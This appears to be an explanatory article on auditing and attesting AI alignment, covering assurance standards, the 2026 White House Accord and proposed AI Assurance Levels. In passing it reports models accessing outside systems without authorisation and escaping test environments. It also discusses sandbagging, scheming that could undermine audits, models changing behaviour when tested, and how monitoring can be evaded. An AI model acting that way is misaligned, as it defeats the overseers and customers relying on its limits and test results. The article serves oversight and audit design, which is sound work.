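# Institutions for verifying AI alignment: attestation, auditing and accountability

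## What an attestation of alignment claims, and who takes part in it

An attestation of AI alignment is a signed statement that a specific claim about an AI system, or about the company behind it, meets stated criteria. The signer is accountable for it. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is monitoring it. Developers measure alignment with evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and publish some of the results. Outsiders can seldom repeat these tests, so they must either trust the company or rely on an independent party that has checked its claims.

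Buyers of shares, toasters and food mostly rely on independent checkers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these. They also argue that publishing more would not close the gap, because companies have good reason to keep many of the relevant details confidential and because only experts can interpret them. Several of them work at organisations that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and so have a stake in the growth of auditing, but their point about confidentiality holds regardless.

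### The vocabulary of checking

Most of the terms come from two trades. One certifies products, factories and organisations, and takes its definitions from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements that were already written down. An evaluation can provide information for an audit without being an audit itself. For example, an evaluation might find that a model stays within its permissions in 97% of test runs, but nobody can say whether the model passed until someone has set the percentage required.

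Attestation comes at the end, when the checker has reviewed the evidence, decided that it shows the requirements are met, and issued a statement saying so. An attestation in this sense is always favorable to the company, unlike an audit, which can have an unfavorable result.

The name of an attestation depends on who issues it and what it covers. A declaration is a maker's attestation about its own product, and a certification is one issued by an independent body. Accreditation is an independent attestation by a higher body that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

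ISO/IEC also sort checks by the position of the person who carries them out:

- First-party checks come from the maker, and they include the work of an outside consultant whom the maker controls. A security firm that attacks a model on the developer's instructions, under the developer's direction, is therefore still doing a first-party check.
- Second-party checks come from someone with a user's interest in the product. A bank that tests an AI agent before buying it falls here, and so, perhaps surprisingly, does a regulator enforcing consumer protection law.
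- Third-party checks come from someone who is independent of the maker and has no user's interest either.

The other vocabulary comes from accounting, where the international standard for checking anything except past financial figures is ISAE 3000. Its Malaysian edition is the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Auditors already apply the standard to sustainability reports and statements of legal compliance. Every engagement under it has at least three parties: a responsible party, who is responsible for what is being examined and usually makes the claim about it; a practitioner, who checks the claim; and intended users, who rely on the result. The practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or an intended user.

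All three parties can exist even when only one company is involved. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, allows for a check on management whose results only the company's own board will read. An AI developer's board could commission such a check on its safety team, and the public would learn nothing from it.

Accountants also distinguish assurance from "agreed-upon procedures", a more limited service in which the practitioner carries out steps the parties have agreed on and reports the factual findings without a conclusion. An outside evaluator who runs an agreed set of tests on a model and publishes the scores does something similar. Even if the tests are done very well, the evaluator hasn't given a conclusion about whether a claim is true.

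### One claim, worked through

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that carries out tasks on a customer's computers without approval of each step, and states, "this model does not act outside its authorised scope." California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after a series of alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including the July incident at the AI company Hugging Face. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the state also calls OpenAI's public safety statements misleading.

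An assurance engagement has five elements: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence, and a written report containing the conclusion. In the example, the developer is the responsible party, an audit firm is the practitioner, and the users are customers, insurers and perhaps a regulator.

The subject matter is the behaviour of one version of the model, with one set of tools and safeguards. This is much narrower than alignment, since a model could stay within its permissions and still deceive its user about the quality of its work. ISAE 3000 permits an engagement on a single aspect where suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, and the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. The auditor should also consider whether the chosen aspect meets the needs of the report's users, or whether the company has left out something more important on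 which it did worse. There are no agreed criteria for "aligned", so attestations will have to cover single aspects like this one.

Criteria turn the claim into something that two competent people could check and agree on. For the coding agent they might run as follows:

- Before each task, the customer lists in writing the systems, accounts and kinds of action open to the agent.
- Any attempt to go beyond the list counts as a breach, even if a technical barrier stops it.
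- The count covers a fixed set of test tasks and a random sample of real customer sessions with logging switched on.
- The claim stands if no breach touches a third party's system and other breaches occur in fewer than one session per thousand.

ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, which rules out vague descriptions of expectations such as "The model behaves responsibly." The list above comes closer to meeting these requirements, but a critic could object that it is incomplete because it leaves out unlogged sessions and the developer's internal use of the model. It may also not be neutral if the developer picked the test tasks.

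An agent's action can be "authorised" in the technical sense without being legally authorised. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to reach a resource, but not under whose legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. If an employee gives the agent a password that also opens a client's database, whatever the agent does there is technically in scope but may legally be a trespass. Under the criteria above, the customer's written list decides the question for the auditor, though a court might see it differently.

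No sample can support a claim as strong as "does not", either. If 3,000 independent sessions contain no breach, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence) puts the true rate below about one in a thousand, for sessions like those in the sample. This is why the criteria set a threshold. Whether tests can support any stronger claim is a separate dispute.

Evidence for the example would include session logs, the results of tests that the auditor reruns, records of past incidents, and interviews with the staff who monitor the agent. As a general rule under ISAE 3000, evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and what the auditor observes directly is more reliable than what somebody reports. Internal records are more reliable when the controls over them work, so an auditor who relies on the developer's logs has to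 find out who could have altered or deleted them. The auditor must also ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant, but that confirmation is never enough by itself. A large amount of weak evidence does not make up for a lack of good evidence.

The signed conclusion might then read:

> This report is addressed to the board of the developer and the customers of Agent M. We examined the developer's statement that Agent M, version 4.2, did not act outside its authorised scope between 1 July and 30 September 2026, measured against the criteria in the annex. The criteria do not cover sessions in which the customer had switched off logging. In our opinion, the statement is fairly stated in all material respects. We signed this report in the firm's name in London on 20 November 2026.

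A full report would also include a summary of the work, the duties of the developer and the auditor, and the quality and independence rules the audit firm follows. Readers can easily miss the sentence about logging, and those who do will think the auditor claimed more than it did.

If the auditor found two breaches that the developer's statement omits, it would issue a qualified opinion, accepting the statement "except for" those omissions. If the problem affected the whole statement, the auditor would issue an adverse opinion. If the developer withheld a large part of the logs, the auditor might disclaim any conclusion.

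### How much assurance, and for how long

The opinion above gives reasonable assurance. The auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and affirms that the claim is fairly stated. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk and reports only that nothing came to its attention that would make it think the claim is materially wrong.

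For the coding agent, limited assurance might mean interviewing the monitoring staff, reading the incident register and looking for unusual changes in the monthly breach rate. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would choose and examine its own sample of the raw logs. It would probably also test the monitoring, for instance by staging forbidden actions to see whether they trigger an alert.

Limited assurance covers a wide range. Under ISAE 3000, even the weakest kind must raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential, and the strongest stops just short of reasonable assurance. Because the level varies so much, the report must summarise the work done. It must also state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Two "limited" reports on rival agents could therefore rest on very different amounts of checking.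 Under the standard, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful if a wrong conclusion would hurt users badly enough. An agent with full access to a hospital's network looks like such a case, although developers will be drawn to limited assurance because it is faster and costs less. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, since auditors sample and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate four-step scale for frontier AI audits, the AI Assurance Levels.

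A conclusion also applies to a specific date or period. Concluding that an agent met the criteria on 30 September requires evidence about one configuration on one day. Concluding that it met them from July to September is harder, because the auditor must cover every version and settings change during those months. The auditor promises nothing about October in either case, although that is mostly what customers want to know about. After signing, the auditor has no duty to keep testing, but it must respond if it learns of a fact that would have changed the report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

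### Certifying the company, or giving an opinion on the model

When companies advertise an AI certificate, they often mean one for a management system, the policies and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its affairs. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, notes that people mostly associate certification with such systems. ISO 9001 covers quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and improves its handling of AI systems. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue the certificates.

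For the coding agent, such a certificate would assure a customer that the developer has a working process for assessing the agent's risks and dealing with problems. The agent could still break its limits every day, as long as the developer dealt with each breach as the process prescribes. An ISAE 3000 opinion can address the agent's behaviour directly. But ISAE 3000 governs the auditor's work and contains no requirements for AI models, so the parties have to supply their own criteria, and weak criteria produce weak assurance even if the auditor's work is excellent. The standard also allows an opinion on a company's internal controls, which would be much closer to the certificate. A reader therefore learns more from the subject matter and the criteria than from the name of the standard.

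### Where trust can fail

An attestation can go wrong at five points between the model and the person relying on the statement. The first is the measurement. If the test tasks miss the situations in which the agent misbehaves, or if the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, even a careful and honest auditor will sign a false statement.

Developers also control outsiders' access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues describe developers granting this access through one-off contracts, on terms the public rarely sees, and keeping substantial influence over timing, scope and publication. ISAE 3000 gives auditors some protection, since they must normally decline an assurance engagement if the client's restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion. They also may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance merely because they lack sufficient evidence. But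 a firm needs other clients to be able to turn one away, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

The company that makes the claim may also hire the auditor, which can threaten the auditor's independence. The accounting profession addresses this with an ethics code that requires firms to deal with threats such as self-interest, familiarity and intimidation.

The fourth is publication. The report usually goes to whoever commissioned it, and the auditor may restrict its use to named readers. A developer that fails an audit may have no certificate to show, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that never asked for one.

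The body that issued a statement of conformity can suspend or withdraw it, but ISO/IEC note that the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. Local law and the facts of the case determine whether an auditor owes anything to a customer who relied on its report.

Views differ on which institution should secure each of these points. Some would leave measurement and control with the developers, who know their systems best, and add outside review that the developers agree to. Others would rely on independent auditors with deep access to the company. A third group would also have the state license those auditors and make the audits compulsory. A fourth wants governments to test the models themselves. A fifth would rely on courts and insurers, expecting that if they make wrong statements expensive enough, developers and auditors will have their own reasons to get the measurement right.

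## The case for company controls with voluntary outside review

Those who want developers to lead on verification start from cases where the developer has the knowledge to investigate an agent and the ability to stop it. If the coding agent from the earlier example starts trying passwords on a client's network, the developer's staff can read the logs, see which permissions the agent had, work out whether a recent training change explains the behaviour, and switch the agent off. A regulator would first have to hear about the incident and then ask the developer what happened.

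Outsiders can't easily acquire that knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), notes that rerunning a developer's test may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including exact prompts and scoring rules, which is often difficult to arrange. Some of that material is commercially sensitive. The Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it is probably right that few outside organisations can yet do the work rigorously and securely, and a law requiring outside review of every model would soon lead to a shortage of reviewers.

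The National Law Review warns that if regulators prescribed every technical safeguard, the rules could quickly become obsolete. For example, a rule written for chatbots would have covered harmful text but not the passwords and network access that matter for an agent. A company can change its own controls the same week a new risk appears.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement based on this view, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to press accounts collected in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). The accord came after Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude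 models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI reported models reaching beyond their test environments, as Mascellino recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

The signatories of the AI accord released by the White House agreed to four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording.

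**Internal controls.** Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". The company would limit the coding agent's credentials, set an alarm to go off when the agent tries to leave its permitted systems, and give staff the power to stop it.

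An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems. For example, it might time how long the night staff take to respond to a staged breach.

**An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work. The assessment covers the controls and not the model, so a good result, like a management-system certificate, would leave open how the agent itself behaves. Because an evaluator is enough, a company could arguably satisfy this layer with test scores and never obtain an audit opinion.

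**An independent committee of the board.** Directors on the committee receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what the auditors find. The National Law Review argues that management may gain a great deal from releasing a model quickly, even when tests have found unresolved risks, and that the committee puts those risks before people whose job is to oversee management. The signatories did not settle what the committee must do when it receives a bad report.

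### The December deadlines

The accord had no timeline when the companies signed it. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met their representatives and agreed on some dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how they will introduce technical controls that monitor alignment in critical areas.
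- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for their controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) says the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, though it also calls the agreement nonbinding.

The order of the dates is odd. The technical controls come first in the accord, but in December the companies owe only an announcement about them. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes the White House statement more fully on this point, and the companies promise "a roadmap and timeline". The reported commitments include no date for having the controls in operation. The auditor may also be in place a month before the minimum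 standards are. In assurance terms, it would then have a client and a subject matter but no agreed criteria. It could usefully spend January helping to write them, but it would then have to judge the company against standards it had helped to draft.

### The three lines model

Little of this is new to corporate risk managers, who have long organised their work in "three lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, publishes the best-known version. The first line is the managers who run an activity, who are responsible for its risks and operate the controls. The second is specialists in risk or compliance, who advise and monitor those managers and challenge their decisions. The third is internal auditors, who check the other two lines and answer to the board, which makes them independent of management. External auditors are outside the three lines.

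In the three lines model, the accord's internal controls belong to the first line. The outside auditor, like a financial auditor, falls outside the three lines, and the board committee does part of the board's job. The internal team is harder to place. The signatories call its members "internal" auditors and have them report to the committee, which suggests the third line, but the team must also make sure problems get fixed, which is closer to second-line work. Companies that follow the model separate these jobs because an auditor who managed a repair would later have to judge it. An AI developer that forms one team by 31 December and gives it both jobs will combine the second and third lines.

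One of the better arguments for the accord is that its structure is familiar. Companies know how to staff it, and directors know how to read its reports. The National Law Review describes the sequence of management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight as common in corporate compliance. But its examples of industries that rely on independent testing include finance and healthcare, where companies also answer to regulators who can punish them. The structure's success in those industries is therefore weak evidence that it works without a regulator.

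### What developers attest for themselves

Much of what the public knows about how frontier models behave comes from documents that the developers write. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary these are declarations.

The basic document is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a typical framework has two stages. Internal teams first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone develop biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The developer therefore usually sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result.

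Other documents report how the rules worked in practice. A system card describes the tests that a developer ran on a particular model. A risk report is broader and describes the dangers a company's models pose, its safeguards, and how much risk the company thinks remains.

A safety case goes further by laying out the reasoning so that readers can challenge it. It contains a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions under which it holds. For the coding agent, the claim might be that it can't reach any system outside the customer's list. The evidence would be a few thousand test sessions and a description of the network barrier, and one assumption would be that the agent can't obtain new credentials. A reviewer who found a password in a shared folder could show that this assumption is false, and the case unsound, without testing the model.

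The Forum lists flaws that reviewers commonly find in such reasoning. Some developers treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and others assume that attackers won't try simple tricks. The Forum also admits that the documents describe how a system's designers intended it to work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 to use safety cases for training. A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release because the finished model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. More of the argument has to rest on containment: what the model can reach while it trains, who is watching, and how fast they can stop the run. The incidents behind the accord, in which models escaped during testing, suggest that a case written only at release would come too late.

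Declarations like these carry some legal risk for the company. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has cut back enforcement over AI products' capabilities but still pursues companies that deceive consumers about them. A developer that publishes a precise but false claim therefore faces more legal risk than one that publishes a vague claim, and without a duty to publish, this may encourage companies to be vague.

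### The role the Forum gives to outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's position is that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal processes. It sees three uses for them:

- Confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's own work. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for doing AI research autonomously, an outsider might rerun those particular tests.
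- Robustness, in which assessors apply their own methods. The Forum names METR, which tests how well models carry out research on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend). Attacks on a model's safeguards also belong here.
- Supplementation, in which outside experts extend the developer's own testing. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that nobody at the company knows how to write. Where the developer directs this work, it is still a first-party check.

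Outside review is limited because developers decide its terms. They choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they think is most likely to produce useful results. They provide only the minimum information necessary, and they protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Forum describes what its members do or are considering, without prescribing it, and says that members often differ in their aims and methods. Its report, published in August 2025, does not cover auditing in the broader sense, so the external auditor in the accord would be doing something for which the developers' own body had not described a practice at that time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further than the Forum's minimum by promising to admit embedded evaluators.

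Parts of the Forum's report are hard to reconcile with its conclusion. According to the report, outsiders who rerun tests often find subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in the original implementation, scoring methods with hidden biases, or results that change when a prompt is slightly reworded. The people who know the system best made these errors. If the developer also chooses which tests outsiders may rerun, it largely determines which of its errors they find.

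### Promises without a penalty

Critics first point out that the accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, and nothing on an auditor's qualifications, independence, methods or reporting. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no common auditor and no single testing method. One company could commission six months of work on raw logs and another a week of interviews, and both could announce in January that they had met their commitment.

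Politics can also affect the choice of auditor. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work. Many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Without published qualifications for auditors, a company can choose one because it is acceptable in Washington rather than for its skill.

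The accord does have some government supervision. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). One of its working groups deals with the accord, and another official is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The FTC has also opened an investigation of several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). However, the investigation concerns unfair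 or deceptive practices and consumer risks, and missing the 31 December deadline is not in itself an offence.

The mixed record of the voluntary White House commitments of July 2023 gives some idea of what to expect. A year on, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, MIT Technology Review found progress on attacking models to find their weaknesses, on cybersecurity and on watermarking, but more work to do on public reporting of what systems can do and on channels for outsiders to report problems. The companies had done better on the promises they could keep internally than on those that would have let others check them. FedScoop also cautions that they might have taken some of these steps without any pledge. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, judges big technology companies' self-regulation more harshly, calling it "a proven failure" in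 ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

Another weakness, which Anthropic's safety framework illustrates, is that whoever makes a voluntary promise can withdraw it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if the most cautious developer stops alone, the others carry on and the less cautious ones set the pace. But a company is most likely to be in a close race when its models are among the most capable in the world, which is also when the old pledge would have mattered most. The argument also counts against relying on voluntary promises, because a rule that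 bound every developer would remove the fear of falling behind.

The companies have replies to these criticisms. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and something the whole industry could agree to. Fewer companies might well have signed stricter terms. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even this text, though their representatives were at the same lunch. The signatories also wrote that it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defends the balance by arguing that the freedom that lets companies improve their models also lets them improve safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubts that the leading companies' intentions match the public's interest closely enough to justify so much trust. Even Dario Amodei, who signed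 for Anthropic, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The developers' strongest arguments are about who should run the controls, and few critics want a government department to do that. These arguments give much weaker support for keeping outside review voluntary. The worry about obsolete rules applies to detailed technical requirements. It has little force against a law that required companies to have working controls, let a qualified outsider test them, and give the findings to an independent board committee, but left the technical details open. The National Law Review, which argues for flexibility, suggests that Congress could pass such a law. California is already considering a stricter form of compulsory audit.

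## The case for independent auditors with deep access

Supporters of independent auditing agree that developers know their own systems best, and conclude that outsiders should therefore see much of what developers see. Brundage and colleagues set out this position in detail. In what they call frontier AI auditing, independent experts use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They also judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, including the developer's own safety framework, the law and good industry practice. This second task matters because developers' claims are often too vague to verify.

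Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser, and left in October 2024. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was launching the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier models and works on auditing standards. His co-authors on the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, though not all of them endorse every claim in it.

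### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still miss risks in how the company uses and protects it. Suppose the auditor finds that Agent M, the coding agent from the earlier example, stays within its permissions. The developer's researchers may be using an internal version with wider permissions. The developer may relax a filter the week after the audit, or add a tool for some customers only. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may carry it out when software breaks the job into many small steps. Even if the service customers use has strong security, the model's weights may also sit on a research server that is easier to break into. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested.

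Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, because the auditor has taken a part for the whole. To avoid them, auditors would examine the company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Unexplained chip use could reveal an undisclosed training run. Governance covers who decides on training and release, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff cut corners. Examining governance also helps auditors decide how far to trust a document, since a safety report is less reliable if its writer was under pressure to approve a launch.

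The incidents behind the White House Accord support the wider scope for audits, because models escaped during testing, which an audit of released products alone would not have covered.

Alignment falls under unintended behaviour, one of four categories of risk that the auditors would examine under the proposal. The others are deliberate misuse, information security, and harms that arise between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence.

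### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how confident an auditor is in its conclusion. It doesn't measure safety, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. At the two lower levels, auditors can catch errors but will probably miss fraud. At the two upper levels, they also try to catch deliberate deception.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, a small team examines one system. It sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the model's written reasoning, and can switch the safety filters on and off. The company also provides an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards, a few interviews and written statements about training. The team runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities and tries to get round the safeguards. It can find capabilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policies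 and its documentation. But it relies largely on what the company tells it, so it can't detect a hidden training run or staff who ignore the written procedure. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first examples.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety cases and information about past incidents. They repeat some of the company's tests and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They also take a statistical signature of the model to check that customers are using the one they tested. This work can reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice.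 The auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

AAL-2 also involves interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff, who must feel free to speak. OpenAI fired three employees this autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, their former colleagues may now be more guarded with an auditor.

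At AAL-3 (high assurance), several auditing organisations have full access to the models, including their weights, and may examine any system, process or decision. They watch training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. Automated monitoring checks for changes in the models' behaviour, and a certificate becomes invalid when something material changes. Someone other than the audited company must fund the audits. Auditors could detect most concealment this way, but not tampering in the chip supply chain or a company that had compromised the monitoring itself.

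AAL-4, very high assurance, borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be necessary to check an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs and take apart sample chips to look for interference. They should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs, but could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

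The paper's estimates of time and cost, which date from January 2026, are rough:

| Level | Duration | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

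Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which they loosely define as those that came within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They set no deadline for AAL-2, but the period in which they expected it to become practical has passed, and the companies seem to be running late. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that the details of Faculty's access had not been settled.

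The companies have more reason to worry about trade secrets than about cost. Reuters notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### What the level changes for Agent M

Suppose the developer again states that Agent M, version 4.2, did not act outside its authorised scope between July and September. For AAL-1, an auditor might build an imitation company network, leave a few passwords lying around, and set the agent to work in it for three weeks. If nothing went wrong, the auditor could write:

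> In 3,000 test sessions with Agent M, version 4.2, we found no attempt to act outside the authorised scope. We relied on the developer's statement that customers use the same version. We did not examine customer sessions.

This is useful to a buyer, but it provides no evidence about the period in the developer's claim. The agent might have entered a client's database in August, and the auditor could not know.

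For AAL-2, the auditor would spend several months on the work and could say more:

> We repeated a sample of the developer's tests and obtained the same results. The model we tested matched the one customers were using on the dates we checked. We found no breach in the customer sessions and incident records that we sampled for July to September 2026. Staff followed the release procedure for version 4.2. We have assumed that our samples are representative and that the developer concealed nothing.

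The auditor can now support the claim itself, at least for the sampled sessions. But it would have to negotiate access to those sessions, because the logs that Brundage and colleagues list for AAL-2 come from training and testing. To rule out an undisclosed internal version of the agent with fewer restrictions, the auditor would need the continuous access of AAL-3.

### Upper levels that nobody can yet reach

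Critics can object that the assurance levels that could catch a dishonest developer don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues largely conceded this in January, when they called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The hardest problem is showing that nothing has been left out. An employee can disable a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Secrecy makes this harder, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Even a complete check may be out of date the next day.

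Some proposed remedies need no new technology. Companies or governments could pay bounties to whistleblowers, vet auditors before showing them secrets, and divide the secrets among several auditors. Embedded auditors could watch for changes from inside the company, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions.

Other remedies need research. With compute accounting, a developer tracks how it uses its chips, so a large hidden training run would leave a gap in the records. A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer prove a statement about a private model without revealing anything else about it, but such proofs still take too much computation for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only with small systems that were not in production.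 MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts stops a developer from training for the test, but it doesn't show that the evaluator has seen every model.

The objection therefore holds against anyone who claims that auditing can already deal with dishonest developers. It is weaker against AAL-2, since a company can cause harm without deceiving anyone. AAL-2 auditors could find sloppiness such as weak barriers around a test environment, if they sampled that environment.

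The model itself could also deceive auditors. Brundage and colleagues thought in January that there were "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. Those few months have passed, and the checks for sandbagging at AAL-2 are only a partial defence.

### Who may audit

Frontier auditors need expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and sometimes in a speciality such as biological weapons. Few organisations have expertise in all of these areas. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists, as long as the lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole report. For example, an accounting firm might supply the audit procedures and experience with confidential records, and METR might test the models.

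The financial rules resemble those for auditing company accounts. Payment must not depend on the findings. Lead auditors may hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs. Firms keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying too heavily on one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but AI auditors might need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would prefer that developers stop paying auditors directly, though they don't yet recommend a replacement.

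Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. This could exclude many of the best candidates, since much of the expertise is inside the companies. As a compromise, someone who had recently left a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

Standard terms would replace today's one-off contracts and guarantee a minimum of access, independence and reporting, so a company would gain less by looking for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would apply lighter independence rules at AAL-1 and stricter ones at each higher level.

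### The evaluators' letter

Evaluators have made similar demands. In September 2026, after several AI companies had backed the idea of embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by October. The signatories want every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who would examine serious incidents and company practices as well as models.

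The signatories ask for full editorial control, which has since been disputed in contract talks. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and try to reduce them. No frontier developer should own or govern an evaluation organisation, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings.

The condition on other business could be awkward for large consulting and accounting firms, which may also want to sell AI products or advise the companies that make them. Whether Faculty meets it, for example, depends on what else Accenture sells to Anthropic or buys from it.

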